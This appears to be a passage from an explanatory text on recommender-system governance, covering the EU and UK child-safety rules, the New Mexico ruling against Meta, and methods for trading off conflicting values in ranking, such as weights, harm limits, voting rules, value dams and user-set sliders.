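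The EU guidelines explain how platforms can meet their duty under the Digital Services Act to keep minors safe. They are not binding, but the European Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. They come closest to addressing harmful sequences, because they mention content that becomes risky when a minor sees it repeatedly. The British rules mainly require platforms to exclude or demote content, including demoting content that promotes despair or shames people's bodies. A company can protect children in another way if it can show that its approach meets the requirements of Britain's Online Safety Act. Otherwise it risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

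In the United States, the most detailed decision so far comes from New Mexico. The state's case relied on investigators who had set up accounts posing as children, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations, with penalties of $5,000 each, totaling $375 million. After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) puts this money into a fund to repair the harm, with $420 million of it for treatment, although press reports called it a fine.

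Biedscheid accepted that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and draw users down "rabbit holes", but he did not order Meta to change how it ranks content. He considered the state's requests too vague to measure and thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. He also thought that changing how content appears would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He added that restricting autoplay and endless scrolling only for Meta would be unfair because its competitors use the same features.

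The judge was much stricter about the system that recommends people to one another. In a 2019 test, Meta found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts it recommended to suspected groomers. In 2020 an employee wrote that "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. The judge concluded that algorithmic connections between adults and adolescents were the main source of sexual exploitation on the platforms, so he banned such recommendations outright.

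The rest of the order covers features around the feed. Meta must hide like counts from minors by default, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. It must also explain rabbit holes to new teenage users and tell them how to reset their recommendations. A time limit reduces the number of harmful posts a teenager can see but not their share of the feed, so a teenager whose feed is almost all self-harm videos could still watch them for about three hours a day.

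These protections require Meta to know which users are minors, but federal privacy law limits the data it can collect from children under 13 to determine their age. They also apply only in New Mexico. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing them and planned to appeal. In PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the former federal prosecutor Neama Rahmani argues that Congress should set uniform rules instead. Other courts may go further in the meantime. WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports that 29 states have sued Meta together in federal court and eight more have sued in their own courts, including Tennessee, where a trial was under way in August.

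A state that wants a court to change the ranking could answer one of Biedscheid's objections by proposing a measurable limit. For example, related videos about dieting or self-harm could be limited to at most 5% of a month's recommendations for the worst-affected 1% of teenage accounts. Meta could calculate this figure and an auditor could check it, provided they agreed on which videos to count. The constitutional objection would remain, because even a precise limit on repetition changes which posts the company shows.

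## Deciding between values that conflict

A limit on dieting videos protects teenagers at risk of an eating disorder. It also hides sensible advice from other teenagers and reduces the audience of the people who make the videos. A better design can often reduce such a conflict, but somebody has to decide how to handle whatever conflict remains.

### Three kinds of conflict

Stray and colleagues distinguish conflicts between people, between kinds of stakeholder and between values.

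Users' interests conflict when a policy helps some and harms others. Suppose a new model for a music service lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of 900 listeners with mainstream tastes and raises it by 20 points for each of 100 listeners with unusual tastes. Total satisfaction rises by 1,100 points, but nine listeners in ten are slightly worse off. Mladenov and colleagues have proposed a recommender that trades small losses of this kind for large gains.

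*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a conflict between stakeholders. A streaming service may earn more by favouring popular songs, which makes it harder for lesser-known artists to build an audience. The paper also describes a simulated shop that recommends the most profitable items above some minimum predicted rating. Profit is highest when the minimum is 4.5 out of 5. At 4.9 the shop has few profitable items to choose from, and at 3.0 customers ignore many of the recommendations. Lowering the minimum to 4.5 therefore raises profit but is worse for customers, and lowering it further is worse for both.

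Values can conflict within one person, who may want entertainment tonight and a better understanding of the news by the end of the year. The interests of individual users can also conflict with those of society. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, the alternative rankings slightly reduced polarisation but made the user experience slightly worse.

How an operator can resolve a conflict depends partly on whom the decision affects. It can let a user choose between entertainment and news, but it can't ask listeners with mainstream tastes to decide for everyone else. Some apparent conflicts between groups aren't real, because engineers can sometimes improve recommendations for a poorly served group without making them worse for anyone else. Making well-served users worse off just to close the gap benefits nobody. There is less room for such improvements among creators, because they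 compete for the same limited attention.

### Expression against safety

If people can post anything they like, others may feel threatened. Suppose someone writes that a named shopkeeper "should get out of this town while he can". The writer wants to speak, and the shopkeeper wants to feel safe. The shopkeeper's expression is also at stake, because he may stop posting if he is frightened.

The operator can also leave the post on the author's page but stop recommending it. If the author has 200 followers and the recommender would have shown the post to 5,000 strangers, this cuts its audience by 96%. That seems a reasonable response to a post that is menacing but ambiguous. It is not enough for a credible threat, since one of the 200 followers might act on it, and it would be too much for a harsh review of the shop. The shopkeeper may hate the review as much as the threat, so the operator has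 to judge how serious the danger is and not rely on the shopkeeper's discomfort alone.

### Privacy against usefulness

Some people with an undiagnosed disease would benefit if a platform inferred it from their searches, but many do not want an app to guess at their health.

Suppose 100 of an app's 100,000 users have a disease, and a model flags 1,000 people, including 70 of the 100. Showing medical information only to those flagged would reach 70 people who need it, but the system would wrongly class 930 others as ill. If the app instead showed the information once to everybody, it would reach all 100 without inferring anything. This would take up one slot in each user's feed, which is trivial for one disease but would not be if the app did the same for 500 diseases.

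The conflict is therefore serious only when there are many such messages or when the information must be tailored to the person to be useful. In those cases, the operator can ask for permission first, which respects both values but helps only the people who agree.

### A request for dieting videos

Stray and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos are bad for people with eating disorders. They ask whether the operator may refuse if the user requests such videos, and whether it is obliged to.

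The main reason to grant the request is autonomy, since adults are entitled to take risks with their own health. The system may also be wrong to infer an eating disorder, because a boxer trying to make a weight class or a person with newly diagnosed diabetes may search for much the same things. The main reason to refuse is that the request may be a symptom of the illness. Someone may want the videos in the evening but, on reflection the next morning, wish they had never seen them.

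For adults, it is probably best to stop recommending dieting videos but still show them in response to a search. Someone the system has wrongly flagged then loses little, so the operator does not need to be very sure of its inference. Blocking searches would take away much more and would require far stronger evidence than viewing habits can provide. The operator could also avoid guessing at anyone's health by asking users whether they want fewer such videos, or by capping them for everyone.

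The case for refusing is stronger when the user is a child, because adults already make many health decisions for children. Videos that teach people to starve themselves don't raise the same dilemma, since an operator can exclude them for everyone.

### Weights and limits

Once designers have found the best options they can, they still have to choose one. Suppose an operator has tested three ranking policies:

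| Policy | Satisfaction, out of 100 | Harmful exposures per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 12 |
| Q | 66 | 5 |
| R | 64 | 6 |

The operator can drop R, because Q satisfies people more and exposes them to less harm. A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. P and Q are both efficient, so the operator cannot use this test to choose between them. The test also depends on accurate measurements. With 10,000 users per policy, the operator would have counted 50 harmful exposures under Q and 60 under R, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

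One way to decide is a weighted sum:

score = satisfaction − *w* × harmful exposures

P scores 70 − 12*w* and Q scores 66 − 5*w*, so Q scores higher when *w* is above about 0.57. To choose between them, the operator only has to decide whether one more harmful exposure per 1,000 users is worse than losing about 0.57 points of satisfaction, which it can do without an exact value for *w*.

Burke and colleagues suggest that operators could learn such judgements by showing experts pairs of results and asking which is better overall. If an expert prefers Q to P, then *w* is above 0.57. If the same expert would also choose an imaginary policy with 72 points and 7 exposures over Q, then *w* is below 3. Comparing more pairs would narrow the range further.

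The other way is to set a limit on harm. If the operator allows at most 8 harmful exposures per 1,000 users, it rejects P and chooses Q, the more satisfying of the remaining two, regardless of how much weight anyone puts on harm.

A limit can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose the limit is 10 and engineers come up with policy S, which scores 67 for satisfaction with 9 exposures. They would now choose S, although it has four more exposures than Q and only one more point of satisfaction. No weight would lead to this choice, because S scores higher than Q only if *w* is below 0.25, and P scores higher than S whenever *w* is below 1. A limit alone gives engineers no reason to stay well below it. An operator can fix this by combining a firm limit with a penalty for each exposure within it.

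As with rights, a limit suits a serious harm that falls on people who get little of the benefit. It also works well when an outsider has to check compliance, or when people agree on what is intolerable but not on how much of one value to give up for another. A weight is better for everyday choices such as how much variety to put in a playlist, where the same listener enjoys both variety and familiar songs, and a little more of one makes up for a little less of the other.

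One objection is that a limit only hides the weight. An operator that picks Q over P gives up 4 points to avoid 7 exposures, so it must think avoiding each exposure is worth at least 0.57 points. That rate holds for this decision but need not apply to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes one conception in which two values are incommensurable if there is no true general ranking of one against the other. David Wiggins puts it as there being no general way in which the two trade off across all situations. On this view, an operator can reasonably choose Q for its main feed without committing to the same rate in a feed for children.

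### Adding up preferences

The weight or limit should presumably reflect the views of more people than just the engineers who enter it. Social choice theory, which began in economics, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In its basic form, each person assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a *social welfare function* combines the numbers into a total. The operator then picks the policy with the highest expected total. People can include concern for others in their numbers, since a listener may also care whether musicians are treated fairly.

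Recommenders already combine many people's likes and viewing times to rank posts for somebody else, but this does not give people a say in the system's aims. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats stakeholders as voters and a system's possible outputs as candidates. It points out that many AI systems ignore such votes or have no way to receive them, and compares this to an extreme form of dictatorship.

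The result of a vote depends on the voting method. Suppose 100 people vote on policies P, Q and S. For 51 of them, each harmful exposure lowers satisfaction by 0.4 points, so they rank the policies P, Q, S. For the other 49, it lowers satisfaction by 1.1 points, and they rank them Q, S, P.

| Method | P | Q | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Borda count (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | 102 | 149 | 49 | Q |
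| Average of everyone's scores | 61.1 | 62.3 | 60.3 | Q |

P wins each of its pairwise votes by 51 to 49. Q wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last, and it has the highest average score because the minority cares more about the difference. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar contrast in job recommendation, where methods based on pairwise majorities favour the matches most voters want, while the Borda count also tends to favour more niche objectives. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Voida and colleagues, 2024) uses voting methods inside a recommender to combine several definitions of fairness that different stakeholders might hold.

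The choice of options can matter as much as the choice of method. Without S on the ballot, P would have won the Borda count by 51 to 49. Adding S, which nobody ranks first, makes Q the winner, so whoever draws up the ballot can influence the result.

This problem is general. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method that uses only rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) explains that asking voters for scores instead of rankings avoids this limit. But scores can be added meaningfully only if one person's 60 means about the same as another's, and people may not report them honestly. If the 51 voters claimed not to mind harmful exposures at all, P would have the highest average. Outsiders can cheat too. In earlier research the paper cites, fake profiles making up 1% of users led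 one type of recommender to suggest a chosen item a hundred times as often.

People's honest answers about what they want can mislead for some of the same reasons as their clicks. Stray and colleagues add that people may be coerced or may have learned to expect little. Formal methods for finding out what people prefer, such as long series of paired choices, also require a lot of effort from participants.

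Even if designers knew everyone's preferences perfectly, they would still have to make moral decisions. They choose what people vote on and who may vote, including whether to count people who never use the app and whether to give a community's moderators extra votes. They also decide which rights no majority can overrule. For example, an operator should not let a town vote on showing a shopkeeper's address to everyone, even if most residents would support it.

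### Value dams and flows

Value-sensitive designers have a simpler technique that does not require a total score. They first remove any option that meets a *value dam*, a strong objection from even a small share of stakeholders, as the team that built the recommender for Wikipedia did. They then favour the remaining options that appeal to many people, called *value flows*. Jessica Miller and colleagues used this technique in 2007 to design a system for sharing code and knowledge within a large software organisation, where reputation could conflict with privacy and anonymity. Projects have typically set the threshold for a dam at around 7–10% of stakeholders, though there is no agreed way to choose it.

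Here is an invented survey about dieting videos, with a threshold of 8%:

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse them to anyone the system thinks is ill | 18% | 30% | Removed |
| Cap them for everyone | 4% | 46% | Kept |
| Ask each user whether they want fewer | 3% | 61% | Preferred |
| Change nothing | 12% | 25% | Removed |

The technique protects minorities better than a majority vote and is quick. It works best when there are many options, because a small group can veto any of them. Designers should include "change nothing" in the survey. Otherwise, people who like the present system could keep it by objecting to every alternative.

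Designers may still overlook the objections of a very small group. If 3% of users have had an eating disorder and all of them object to an option, their objections fall well short of 8%. Designers can avoid this by calculating the percentages separately for each group of stakeholders, but they then need to know who belongs to which group. That may mean asking people about their health, so even the survey can create a conflict between usefulness and privacy.

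### Who should decide

The company has the data and can test a policy before adopting it, but it also has an interest in the result. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often let engagement dominate decisions about what to launch. Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult more widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. They also note that Spotify tells users, at the bottom of a long page, that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations. They regard even this much openness as rare in the industry.

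A representative panel has less to gain from the outcome. Stray and colleagues mention "digital juries" of users and citizens' assemblies as ways to decide such questions. A panel cannot judge millions of posts, but its members could hear evidence for a few days and then decide whether the limit on harmful exposures should be 8 or 4. They would also have to give reasons, which a vote does not require. Yetim examined value-sensitive design from the standpoint of discourse ethics and found that it lacked explicit methods for reaching decisions by legitimate deliberation and for justifying trade-offs. A panel could fill part of this gap if the company lets it propose its own options and commits to following its decision, or at least to explaining publicly why it did not. In WeBuildAI, stakeholders went further than most panels do by building the ranking function themselves, but for a much smaller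 system, which handled food donations.

The state can bind a company that would otherwise ignore everyone outside it. It can limit measured harms, as it does with pollution, or require a positive value, as a German law does by imposing content diversity obligations on platforms. But a government that sets the weights for ranking political speech could use them against its critics. It is safer for the state to set minimum standards for serious harms and require fair procedures than to decide what an ordinary feed should contain.

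### A test of weights that users set themselves

If each user chooses which values to prioritize, users don't have to agree on them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this approach with Schwartz's 19 values, which range from caring and tolerance to wealth and pleasure. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. A language model rated each post on X for each value. The system multiplied each rating by a weight that the user could set from −1 to 1, then added the results to get the post's score. If someone set caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth would score 3.

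When the researchers tested their labels on 141 people, participants had picked out feeds ranked by a single value in 76.1% of trials. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The researchers randomly let them adjust up to one, two, three, four or five values, or all 19. Participants then saw new posts in two unlabelled feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by their own settings, and had to say which was theirs:

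| Sliders the person had changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 72.6% |
| More than one | 61.5% |
| All participants | 63.4% |

People would pick their own feed 50% of the time by guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise it, they recognised it about 45% of the time after changing one slider and 23% after changing several. Recognition did not fall significantly further as people changed more sliders, although some people who had all 19 complained of too many options.

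The resulting feeds were ordered very differently from X's. The researchers compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 188 feeds from the 47 people who could adjust every slider, tau averaged 0.06, so on average the two rankings put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time. X's order gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, while people's own settings particularly raised posts about the welfare of others.

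Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. The figure of 0.06 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their formula left out engagement and a random shuffle would also average about 0. The settings are better evidence, because they tended to match people's answers to a separate questionnaire about their values (average correlation 0.39).

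The experiments show that people can express values through sliders and often notice the result. But each person took part in only one session, and all of them lived in the United States, so these results don't show whether people would be happier with such a feed or keep using it. They do suggest offering a few controls at a time, because users who can't tell whether a setting has worked can't easily correct it.

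### When one person's choice harms another

Sliders suit conflicts whose effects fall mainly on the user, such as entertainment against news. They are less suitable when other people may be harmed, because the user cannot consent on their behalf. If thousands of users set their sliders to show more posts that mock a religious minority, the people who write those posts gain an audience and a reason to write more, and members of the minority may face hostility in the street. Someone who hides all accurate information about vaccines may go unvaccinated and infect a neighbour who has never opened the app.

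Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move the amount of a value in their feed from what other people see. If posts expressing tolerance made up between 3% and 15% of most people's feeds, a user could reduce them to 3% but not to zero. This would make it harder to shut out opposing values completely, but it ties the limit to what is usual instead of what is harmful. A user who never wants to see another post about wealth would still have to see some, although removing them all would hurt nobody. And if most feeds were full of contempt for a minority, the rule would allow that much contempt in every feed.

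A limit on the harm itself avoids both problems. Users could set their own weights, and the system would apply the same limit on threats or dangerous medical claims to every feed. The people at risk should have a say in that limit, including those who don't use the platform and so can't set any weights.
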